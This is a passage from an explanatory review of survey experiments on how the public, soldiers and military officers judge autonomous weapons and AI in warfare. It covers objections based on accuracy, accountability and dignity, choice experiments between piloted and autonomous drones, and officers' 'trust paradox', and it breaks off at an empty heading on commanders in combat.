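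If the blame account is right and people mainly want someone to answer for a strike, a law that made a named commander liable for everything an autonomous weapon did should reassure them. The law should not reassure them if, as the theory about minds holds, they object because they think a moral decision requires compassion.

### Reducing people to data

Campaigners often argue that a machine that kills people treats them as objects. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote weapons "dehumanize" their targets and reduce them "to data points". Lushenko distinguishes animalistic dehumanisation, which likens enemies to animals and arouses contempt or disgust, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which likens them to things and produces indifference, as when an operator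 sees only a moving heat signature.

Dehumanisation could raise or lower support for autonomous weapons. If people object to them because the weapons degrade their victims, making the degradation more vivid should lower support. But much of the scholarship Lushenko discusses predicts the opposite, because a target who seems less than human is easier to kill.

Lushenko wrote in November 2025 that nobody had tested these claims, and described an experiment to test them. Americans see the target of a drone strike described or pictured in different ways, and the experiment varies whether an operator or a machine has the authority to strike. A parallel survey in Israel tests whether the pattern holds in a country at war. Lushenko expects pictures that portray people as objects to affect support more than words that describe them as animals, but reports no results.

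The nearest evidence comes from two earlier studies in which Lushenko and co-authors measured support for American drone strikes. Changing the target's skin colour, location, sex or gender role did little to raise support. In both studies, support was highest among people who learned none of these details. This fits the idea that a strike is easier to accept when people know nothing about the target, although these people may just have pictured a typical terrorist. Neither study shows that a victim's dignity matters more when a machine makes the decision.

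There is also reason to doubt that people object to treating the target as data. An analyst who looks at a yellow box on a screen also sees the target as data, yet respondents to the survey by Jungherr and colleagues were fairly relaxed about software that picks out targets for air strikes. If dignity explains the public's objection, people must believe that the human decision at the end restores the target's dignity. Some philosophers would agree, but survey answers are weak evidence that the public believes this. Rosendorf and colleagues have tested the dignity and responsibility arguments more directly.

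### Does familiarity help?

People may object to autonomous weapons because they are unfamiliar, since new technologies often frighten people until they use them. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) examined this with two representative samples of 1,000 Americans, one from 2018 and one from 2020. Respondents rated their support for autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons from 1 to 4. The 2020 survey also scored respondents' familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether they used it at home or at work, whether they thought services like Netflix used algorithms, and their answers to two quiz questions.

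Going from low to high familiarity with AI raised support for its use in cars by 9 percent, in surgery by 10 percent and in cyber defence by 6 percent, but had no significant effect on support for its use in weapons. Weapons were also the least popular use in both years, and average support for them fell from 2.20 to 2.03. Prior military service made no clear difference either.

The overall familiarity score did not predict support for autonomous weapons, but when Horowitz and colleagues split it into its parts, people who used AI at home or at work were significantly more likely to support the weapons. The quiz questions, which may have been too hard, did not predict support. About 65 percent of the sample scored 0 or 1 and only three people scored 5, so we can learn little from the data about people who knew AI very well. The data also predate ChatGPT, and many more people have used AI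 since.

The other half of the argument is that familiarity with a task can make people reluctant to hand it over, as experienced drivers may be with driving. The evidence is mixed. More than 60 percent of people who had used ridesharing apps, and so had already let someone else drive, supported autonomous cars, compared with 42 percent of people who had never used the apps. But people without a driving licence were not significantly more supportive than drivers, and people were no more willing to accept autonomous surgery, which they already leave to others, than autonomous cars. In any case, hardly any civilians have chosen targets themselves, so the argument makes more sense for soldiers, who might resist a machine that takes over a skill they have spent years acquiring.

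Familiarity, then, probably explains little of the public's objection to autonomous weapons. The importance of the mission seems to matter more. In 2020, support was 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general and 2.31 for their use in a mission of high importance to national security. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people may set their ethical concerns aside in a severe enough case.

### Which objections would better machines remove?

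The aversion to errors ought to fade first, because better machines make fewer of them, but it could fade slowly. In the airline task, the model made about half as much error as the humans, yet seeing it work still put people off. Better machines may also raise expectations, making each remaining failure seem more shocking.

People also need to compare a machine directly with a human before its better performance makes it more acceptable to them. In another medical experiment, Bigman and Gray asked participants to choose between a doctor and a computer to decide on an operation. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. That share was 72 percent when the computer's success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75. But when other participants rated only one of the two, a 95 percent success rate made neither more acceptable than a 75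 percent rate did, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75 percent. News about a war rarely compares a machine's error rate with a lieutenant's, so its readers are more like the participants who rated only one option.

The objection about minds should fade only in part as machines improve. A machine that plans well may seem more capable of thought, but not of feeling. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, found that people rated ChatGPT as no more able to feel pleasure and pain than a rock, despite its fluency. They held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, the highest rating for any AI system in the study. In Bigman and Gray's three drone experiments, beliefs about the mind could explain part of the gap. Perceived agency accounted for between a fifth and just under half of that part, and perceived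 experience for the rest. If those estimates are roughly right, better performance alone would leave most of this objection in place.

The objections about blame and dignity would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. There would still be nobody to answer for the decision, and the weapon would still choose its victims from sensor data. Changes in the law might solve the problem of blame, but the problem of dignity seems hard to solve without putting a person back into the decision.

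Putting a person back into the decision does seem to change how people feel, even when that person does very little. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a third option in the medical scenario, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is a simple and useful fix for a forecasting tool, but it is more worrying for a weapon, because a button that lets an officer adjust or cancel a strike could satisfy the public whether or not the officer has time to press it.

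## Would people accept autonomous weapons that made fewer mistakes?

Many people say in surveys that they would. When Americans had to choose between a drone flown by a pilot and one that picked its own targets, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Among others told that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, about 62 percent chose it. When it was described as much safer, about a third still wanted the pilot. Opinion probably would not shift as easily in a real war, mainly because nobody could give the public an error rate it had reason to trust.

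### Contingent and non-contingent objections

Some objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning they depend on the limits of current technology, such as the objection that a machine can't tell a shovel from a rifle. Non-contingent objections would apply even to a flawless machine, such as the objection that machines should not decide who dies. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) apply this distinction to public opinion in *Algorithmic Aversion?*.

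Some objections are hard to classify. Someone who wants a person to be liable for a wrongful death could be satisfied by a change in the law, but not if they think justice requires the one who chose the target to answer for it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, discusses the claim that machines will never comply with the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. A good enough machine would refute this claim, since it is about results, but the people who make it believe no such machine is possible. Heller disputes both this claim and the objections that rest on principle.

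Philosophers have tried to explain what would be wrong with a flawless autonomous weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that even a machine whose moral decisions were as good as a human's could not act for the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* describes and disputes this claim. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He concedes that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. Because conventions change, this objection might fade with time even if engineers can't answer it.

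A non-contingent objection can also be outweighed. Someone can believe that it is always worse to be killed by a machine than by a person and still accept the machine if it spares enough children. We therefore need to know both whether people object in principle and how large a gain in safety would outweigh their objection.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer support a ban on autonomous weapons but think the campaign relies too much on the argument that these weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. That argument could become obsolete if the technology improves, and it implies that using machines to kill soldiers is acceptable. They would put human dignity first, and they expect this to work because the public's reaction to the weapons is "mostly visceral".

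### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recruited 999 Americans through the online platform Prolific in June 2022. Participants read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could attack it with either a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous drone, whose computer program would choose the target without further human input. Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, but either might hit civilians by mistake.

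The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. The control version gave no further information. The other four cited data from previous operations showing either that the two drones were equally likely to misidentify civilians or that the remote-controlled drone was more likely to do so. One of the equal-risk versions added that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

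| What participants read | Participants | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about relative risk | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal risk | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal risk, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Autonomous drone modestly safer | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Autonomous drone much safer | 204 | 137 | 67% |

Participants who answered "neither" still had to pick a drone. The shares therefore show which drone people preferred for this strike, but may include people who disliked both.

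The table's counts are reconstructed from the group sizes and odds ratios in the article. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a share of 7 percent corresponds to odds of 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying the odds in one version by the odds ratio gives the odds in the next. Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a share.

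- From no information to equal risk, the ratio is 2.011. The odds become 0.075 × 2.011 ≈ 0.151, and the share is 0.151 / 1.151, or about 13 percent.
- From equal risk to modestly safer, the ratio is 10.24. The odds become about 1.55, and the share is about 61 percent.
- From modestly safer to much safer, the ratio is 1.241. The odds become about 1.92, and the share is about 66 percent.

These shares are about a percentage point lower than those in the table because the 7 percent is rounded. Either 15 or 16 of the 216 people in the control group must have chosen the autonomous drone, but only 16 is consistent with both the published ratios and whole numbers of people in the other groups. The share choosing the autonomous drone rose about four and a half times, although the ratio of 10.24 could easily be misread as a tenfold increase.

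The rise from 7 to 14 percent is the least robust result. It loses statistical significance when the researchers exclude people who failed a question about the stated risk, or when they weight their unusually well-educated sample to resemble the population. Whether or not the rise is real, about 86 percent of people who read that the drones were equally accurate still chose the pilot. When the autonomous drone had a modest safety advantage, only 38 percent did.

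The most natural reading is that many people use human control as a tie-breaker. They want a human to decide if that would not cause more civilian deaths, but they would give this up to save civilian lives. On this reading, the preference for human control is very common but, for about half the public, rather weak.

The experiment's design may make the preference for human control look weaker than it is. Three of the versions differed only in the stated risk, and people tend to use whatever information a questionnaire gives them. Carpenter objected to Horowitz's 2016 experiment on the grounds that a scenario can lead people to set a moral belief aside without giving it up, and that objection partly applies here too. None of the five versions presented the autonomous drone as the more dangerous option, although a new weapon might well be more dangerous.

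### The third who still chose the pilot

When the autonomous drone was much safer, 67 of 204 people still chose the remote-controlled one. Some of them, though not necessarily all, probably objected to autonomous drones no matter how safe they were. In the control group, a few participants wrote that only humans should make such decisions. One said that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands."

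But others may not have believed the stated misidentification rate. Someone convinced that AI makes terrible mistakes has little reason to change their mind because of one line in a questionnaire. Still others may have missed the line, or worried about dangers the rate doesn't cover, such as an enemy hacking the drone.

It is also unclear whether support had levelled off or a larger advantage would have won over more people. The increase from 62 to 67 percent was not statistically significant, but with groups of this size the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14.

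The remaining third is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate of how many people would refuse the safer weapon on principle. The share who have a principled objection could be larger, because many of those who switched to the autonomous drone may have had one too but decided that civilian lives mattered more.

### What people assume about accuracy

To find out what people believe when nobody gives them a number, the researchers showed the control scenario to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks. On average, they guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55 percent risk of misidentifying its target, against 37 percent for the remote-controlled drone. People who thought more favourably of the autonomous drone's accuracy were more likely to choose it. (The article describes the subtraction behind this result the wrong way round, but its interpretation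 is clear.)

The written answers in the main experiment fit these guesses. Most people in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone mentioned errors. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet."

Still, this 18-point gap in expected risk can't fully explain the preference for the pilot. If people preferred the pilot only because they thought the pilot was more accurate, telling them that both drones were equally accurate should have split them roughly in half, but only 14 percent chose the autonomous drone. In the sample of 300, people who guessed that the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot. Participants may have partly disbelieved what they read, but the simpler explanation is that most people also value human control for reasons besides accuracy. They mention accuracy first, perhaps because it is the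 easiest reason to give.

### Accountable officers and human dignity

Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to choose the autonomous drone, though it should have if people mainly want someone to blame. With the risks equal, 16 percent chose the drone when they read about accountable officers and 14 percent when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. A survey of 1,037 other Americans repeated this comparison and again found no effect.

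Most people recognize the accountability problem when someone points it out. In the larger survey, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55 percent said the same about moral responsibility. But those people were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. In the original control group, only 8 of 216 people mentioned responsibility in their own words.

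This is fairly strong evidence against the blame account, although in the scenario officers would answer only for unlawful killings. A drone strike on the wrong house caused by an unforeseeable software fault might not be unlawful, and participants may have suspected this. A scenario in which a named commander would answer for every mistaken death would test the account better.

The evidence on dignity is more complicated. A month after the experiment, 836 of the original participants said how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an autonomous execution machine would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for concern about dignity. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this result did not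 hold up when the researchers weighted the sample, and it was not significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer.

That score is a questionable measure because anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has more or less objected to autonomous weapons already, which explains some of the correlation. When the researchers asked the 1,037 people directly, 71 percent saw no difference between the two drones with respect to human dignity. Yet 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to, and these people were more likely to prefer the pilot.

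Nobody in the control group used the word "dignity" in a written answer or complained that the machine treats people as objects. This is limited evidence, because moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words, as Horowitz noted in his reply to Carpenter, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). But it is awkward for Rosert and Sauer, whose strategy depends on the public responding to arguments about dignity. People seem more drawn to simpler ideas, such as that humans have compassion or that a human ought to make the decision. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend that campaigners combine arguments about immorality with arguments about accidents, which seems sensible given these results.

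### When moral conviction makes opposition stable

It might seem that people who feel morally certain about autonomous weapons would be the hardest to persuade. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that this is only half right. In their theory, the stability of an attitude depends on how strong a moral conviction it carries and also on whether the person cares about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Combining the two gives four kinds of reasoning:

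| | Concerned with what the weapon is | Concerned with what the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong moral conviction** | "It is wrong for a machine to kill a person." | "It is wrong to use a weapon that will kill more civilians." |
| **Weak moral conviction** | "I don't like the idea of robots with guns." | "I doubt that they work well enough to be worth buying." |

The sentences in the table are illustrations, not survey items. The top row matters most because both people in it would sincerely tell a pollster that autonomous weapons are immoral. Evidence that the weapons spare civilians should not change the mind of the person on the left, but it could turn the person on the right into a supporter, perhaps a passionate one who now thinks it immoral to send a less accurate human.

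Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework with two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents held their views for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the drone experiment, where the figure that changed people's minds was about civilians.

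It also shows why some familiar poll results are hard to interpret. Two thirds of opponents told Ipsos that the weapons cross a moral line, but we can't tell from that answer whether they object to the machines themselves or to civilian deaths. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition and deliberately left out opposition that depends on results, so their nine-country survey can't show how common each type is.

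A better measure would be how much improvement each person demands before accepting the AI. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in May 2026 to measure this in about 1,500 Americans. Half consider autonomous weapons and half AI judges, and within each half some read about a fully autonomous system and others about one with human oversight. Participants first choose between humans and AI when the results are the same. The AI then improves by 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and for people who still refuse, by up to 100 percent. The point at which a person accepts the AI is their "switching point", and those who never accept it are "never-switchers".

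The registration sets out this design but contains no results, so the minimum performance that people demand is still unknown. Comparing the groups that read about full autonomy and human oversight should help show whether people object mainly to AI or also to the absence of a human. The objection is mainly to AI if the oversight group demands about as much improvement as the full-autonomy group, while the absence of a human matters too if it demands less. Chan and Kurtis also attach a little money to the answers. One randomly chosen participant can change a $100 donation, which in the weapons groups goes to Stop Killer Robots, but gives up some or all of a 75-cent bonus by doing so. This is a weak test of conviction, though most surveys ask people to risk less.

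### Other countries and other weapons

The drone experiment's participants were all American, and its scenario involved Boko Haram, an insurgent group widely regarded as terrorists. People may be more willing to accept almost any weapon against terrorists. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, addressed both problems through the experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China mentioned earlier. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference, so the American result is unlikely to be peculiar to Americans or to the Boko Haram scenario.

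The Peace Research Center Prague found higher overall support in China than in the other three countries. Chinese respondents were also among the more favourable in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. People in different countries can therefore react similarly to a safety advantage but start from different levels of support. The same improvement might produce a majority in China but not in Germany.

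Evidence on other weapons suggests that good results do not always overcome people's aversion to a weapon. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 1,046 Americans judged military strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian casualties and chance of success. Casualties mattered most, but when casualties and effectiveness were the same, people still had a clear ranking of weapons, with cyberattacks first, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked to a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked.

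Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons. The drone experiment suggests that these weapons do not yet carry a comparable taboo, since a modest safety advantage won over a majority. But a taboo could develop. Decades of treaties, films and photographs of victims have made nuclear and chemical weapons repellent, and a single notorious massacre by an autonomous drone might turn more people against autonomous weapons than any argument about dignity.

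### From a stated error rate to a war

Rosendorf and colleagues conclude that if autonomous weapons eventually prove better than human-operated systems at telling targets apart, "the public will support them." This goes further than their evidence, because their participants learned the error rates from a neutral narrator. In a war, the figures would come mostly from the army that wanted to use the weapon. The enemy would dispute them, and journalists might not be able to reach the site of a strike to check them.

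Even an honest army might not know how often its autonomous weapons make mistakes. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* points out that a program that distinguishes people from trees in training may confuse them in combat, and that an enemy can deliberately deceive it. Researchers once used a piece of tape to make the 3 on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. An error rate from last month's strikes could be badly out of date once the enemy finds a similar way to deceive the weapons.

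Small advantages are also hard to demonstrate. Suppose piloted drones hit the wrong people in 12 percent of strikes and autonomous drones do so in 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an analyst would need about 3,800 strikes of each kind. If the autonomous drones' rate were 6 percent, about 350 of each would be enough. A large air war could supply that many strikes within days, but somebody would have to establish who died in each one. The army would also have to use the two kinds of drone on similar targets, because autonomous drones sent mainly to empty desert would look safer than they were.

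Without figures they trust, people will presumably rely on their own guess that the machine makes more mistakes. Public opinion at the start of a war would then be closer to that of the control group, where 7 percent chose the autonomous drone, than to that of the group that read about a safer drone.

People may also react differently to actual deaths. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments on civilian deaths. Support for using force was lower when the deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental. A government that tries to win support for a drone by announcing that it will misidentify its target in 6 percent of strikes can hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. The figure that made the weapon acceptable might then make each death harder to excuse, though nobody seems to have tested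 this.

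## How do soldiers and officers judge AI on the battlefield?

Soldiers tend to judge an autonomous weapon much as they would any other, by whether it works and whether it might hit their own side, but they also want to be able to stop it. Senior American officers are wary too, yet they support adopting some systems that they say they don't trust. The two groups face different choices, since a soldier under fire has to rely on whatever is available within minutes, while a colonel at a war college is thinking about what the army should buy and train with.

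### Drones and crewed aircraft

The best-known study of soldiers' trust in unmanned weapons began in 2014, well before current AI. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes a survey experiment and interviews with about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, the people on the ground who call in air strikes close to their own troops. They said whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone in various combat scenarios. Human crews flew the drones remotely, so a person decided whether to fire in either case.

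In scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63 percent of controllers preferred crewed aircraft, according to the researchers' original article, quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). The preference was especially clear where the risk of friendly fire was high, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Spotlight on Professor Jacquelyn Schneider*. In interviews, controllers said they would take one A-10 (an attack plane built to support ground troops) with a pilot on board over ten flown remotely.

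Their reasons concerned both the machine and its crew. Drone crews see the battlefield through what soldiers call a "soda straw", a sharp but narrow video picture, whereas a pilot overhead can look around. Some controllers also pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops below, and one said that pilots on the scene who think they can help "will do everything they can". If the narrow view were the only problem, better drones would solve it, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) argued that they would solve many of the troops' concerns. The A-10 question doesn't show which kind of reason mattered more, because the pilot of a remotely flown A-10 would presumably still have the narrower view.

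Askonas and Howard thought the controllers simply didn't know drones well. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq. The two pointed to one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft also flew far more missions, so the comparison is inexact. In the survey, controllers had worked with drones in about a fifth of their strikes. If that ratio held for both wars and the aircraft were equally dangerous, there would have been about four crewed incidents for each drone incident, not dozens. But drones were scarcer in the early years, and a single case is too few to estimate a reliable rate. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had studied what controllers believed, not whether those beliefs were right.

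They also checked whether experience made a difference. Controllers who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among those who had spoken with drone crews more often than average, the share preferring drones doubled, as did the share with no preference. That result fell just short of statistical significance, and controllers who already liked drones may have sought out the crews. Familiarity remains a possible explanation, but the survey gives it little support.

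Because a human made the decision to fire in every scenario, the study can't show how the controllers would have rated an autonomous drone. But it does suggest that requiring a human to approve every strike would not give soldiers all they want. Many of the controllers preferred a pilot overhead, who could see more of the fight and shared some of the danger, to a person deciding from a distant base.

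### What soldiers want from an autonomous weapon

Researchers at the Armaments Center of DEVCOM, the US Army's command for developing new equipment, have since asked soldiers about weapons that choose their own targets. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024, using questionnaires given out online and after field exercises. Eighty-eight people answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated statements about robots on the battlefield.

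Some soldiers said they would never use an autonomous weapon. Others would accept it if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and others would let it identify, target and attack on its own. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report how many held each view. In general, the soldiers were more comfortable with AI that detects targets or keeps watch than with AI that kills, much like the public in the nine-country survey. They expected autonomous weapons to make their units deadlier and lighten their workload, but did not think of them as teammates.

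Many of their doubts were about mundane matters: battery life, bad weather, weight and lost network connections. They also worried that the weapon would not adapt to unexpected events. Some answers implied that soldiers would have to stay close to the machine and watch it more carefully than usual, which would use up some of the labour it was supposed to save.

They asked most clearly for human control at every stage of an attack, above all an emergency stop to prevent harm to civilians or friendly troops. A soldier who wants an emergency stop may not want to approve each shot, because the stop only requires a human on the loop (able to intervene), not in the loop (approving each action).

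Soldiers also set a high standard for accuracy. In their written answers, they wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90 percent of the time, and some wanted 100 percent for friendly troops and civilians. In a separate questionnaire, 22 soldiers said how confident the AI would have to be at different stages of an attack before they acted on its output. The average was 70 to 80 percent.

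These two standards don't fit together well. If an AI's confidence scores are accurate, a quarter of the targets it labels with 75 percent confidence are something else. The soldiers may have meant to check each target themselves, had in mind a response such as sending someone for a closer look, or not connected the two numbers. An army that used the second standard as its threshold for firing could easily violate the first. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution because so few people answered.

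Soldiers said that mostly evidence would raise their trust. Those who would have to make decisions wanted to use the weapon themselves in many different and difficult conditions. Failing that, they wanted to hear from soldiers who had, and to see tests by outsiders with no stake in the result. They also wanted to know how the system had told friend from foe. The experiments with Israeli military personnel support providing such explanations. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier on Security, adding explanations reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful judgments of its advice. For a targeting system, it matters more whether the explanations helped people reject bad advice, which is a separate question.

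### Trust before and after use

The same laboratory tried to measure how trust changes as soldiers use the machines. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, ranging from a tabletop war game to live trials of an armed drone and a four-legged robot with a gun. During one three-week exercise with simulated munitions, 11 platoon members filled in trust questionnaires before and after training on the drone, after platoon missions and after company missions. The laboratory wrote its own questions because existing ones were too general for combat. Some asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank or avoiding friendly fire.

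Repeated questionnaires of this kind could show whether soldiers' trust matches how reliable a system is. For the live drone trial, the researchers assigned 18 soldiers to three groups that were meant to have different levels of success with the drone, but the trial ended when all three drones broke. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned the sights and completed a round of practice.

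The researchers were still analysing the data and report no trust scores from before and after the breakdowns, so it is unclear how the breakdowns affected the soldiers' trust. They also examined the questionnaire using factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. One group concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, another whether it was dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier. A fourth group made little sense, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust.

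Soldiers' judgments of whether the technology works differed from their judgments of whether it is as good as a soldier. Zwald and colleagues found a similar difference among civilians, between interpersonal trust and trust in reliability. If soldiers also have these two kinds of trust, they would trust the reliability of a drone that stopped breaking down sooner than they would feel interpersonal trust in it.

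### Officers and four kinds of AI warfare

Officers help decide whether the army adopts these weapons for soldiers to use. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most participants were mid-career officers, from majors to colonels and their naval equivalents, and some will become generals and admirals. Four groups each read about an AI system that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, while a baseline group read a version without those details. All participants rated their trust in the system and support for it from 1 to 5.

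Lushenko names each combination. In centaur warfare, named after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, people direct machines in battle. In minotaur warfare, named after the creature with a bull's head and a human body, machines direct people, for instance by controlling patrols or groups of warships. In mosaic warfare, human leaders make strategy with the help of algorithms that predict the enemy's moves and compare plans. In singleton warfare, an "AI general" makes the strategy.

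| Type of warfare | Decisions | Oversight | Trust | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | Higher than for singleton | Lower than for minotaur |
| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | Higher than for singleton, but significantly lower than support | Highest of the four, about 6.5 percent from baseline |
| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | 10.5 percent below baseline | Lower than for minotaur |
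| Singleton | Strategic | Machine | 18.8 percent below baseline, the lowest of the four | 18.3 percent below baseline |

Officers in this study trusted AI more for strategic decisions when humans oversaw it, but gave more support to AI overseen by a machine for tactical decisions. Lushenko writes that officers "consistently prefer human control", which fits their trust at the strategic level but not their support at the tactical level.

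If the baseline group had averaged 3 out of 5, a fall of 18.8 percent would be a little over half a point, which is noticeable but modest. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 6.5 percent for minotaur warfare is a rise or a smaller fall. Lushenko does not give the number of participants and calls them a convenience sample that does not represent the American military.

A larger difficulty is that Lushenko describes "machine oversight" in one place as machines controlling humans and in another as weapons that choose targets with the human off the loop. An officer could easily want a drone that hunts rocket launchers where the enemy is jamming the radio, yet refuse to let a computer order a platoon up a hill. Support for minotaur warfare might reflect approval of autonomous weapons, of machines commanding soldiers, or of both.

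### Why support a system without trusting it?

Lushenko calls the gap between support and trust a "trust paradox". It appeared mostly for minotaur warfare, which officers supported significantly more than they trusted. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to embrace it against their own preferences because the army and navy are building new fighting concepts around it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support technology they distrust because their superiors describe it as a game changer.

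Duty is a plausible explanation in a hierarchy. An officer in Lushenko's separate experiment on AI in the war room wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI was a big part of the future. However, the four-cell experiment did not measure whether officers felt this duty. The Pentagon is also promoting AI that helps leaders make strategy, so duty should have produced a similar gap for mosaic warfare, but the paradox was mainly about minotaur warfare. The officers were also willing to admit their distrust, which suggests that any pressure to conform had limits.

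Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow also tended to trust it more, which is evidence against competition with rivals as the explanation for the gap between support and trust. These officers may have been enthusiastic about AI in general, because in the war-room experiment, which randomly varied who else had the technology, officers trusted it about as much whether the other user was China or France. The experiment did not measure support, so rivalry could still affect what officers are willing to adopt.

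Some of the paradox probably comes from comparing answers to two different questions. Trust here means expecting the system to perform reliably, and support means approving of its use. A 3 for trust needn't mean the same as a 3 for support, so it isn't inconsistent to score them differently. An officer who expects a swarm of cheap drones to fail four times in ten might not trust it at all but still want it if the alternative is sending infantry. In the podcast, Lushenko mentions a survey in which army chaplains could judge a drone strike legitimate without supporting it as much. Related attitudes often differ like this, and explaining the difference doesn't require a theory of military obedience.

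The wording of the questions can't fully explain the gap, though, because every group answered the same two questions and the gap was concentrated in one group. The best guess is that officers saw a large benefit in tactical speed and were willing to accept an unreliable machine to get it. Lushenko also thinks they valued the shorter time between finding a target and hitting it. On that reading, the paradox mostly reflects a risk that officers chose to take, though duty may have made some of them more willing to take it.

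Part of the contrast with the air controllers comes from how the studies define "trust." Macdonald and Schneider use the word for willingness to use a drone. They call the belief that it can do the job "confidence," which is close to what Lushenko calls trust. In the same terms, many controllers were unwilling to rely on drones when it mattered most, while the officers supported systems they did not yet believe in. The studies asked about different machines nearly a decade apart, but the difference makes sense if people demand more of a weapon when their own lives depend on it.

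### Cadets

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) studied cadets training to become officers and questioned the assumption that younger soldiers, who grew up with computers, trust AI more than colonels do. According to Lushenko's later account, the study's results were consistent with the finding that service members do not want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, and also showed that cadets care whether the use of AI complies with the law.

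In the podcast, Lushenko adds that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. It is unclear whether he measured an effect of training or expects one. If training can raise trust in machine command, the army can influence the attitudes it is surveying, and lieutenants' trust in a future survey may reflect their training more than the quality of the machines.

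Sparrow argues that people who have lived with a technology all their lives may have learned that the old fears were silly, or they may have stopped noticing what they lost to it. We can't tell which from their comfort with it. In the war-college survey, officers with more education trusted AI less, which is a small reason to suspect the second explanation, though education is not the same as experience with AI.

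### Commanders in combat

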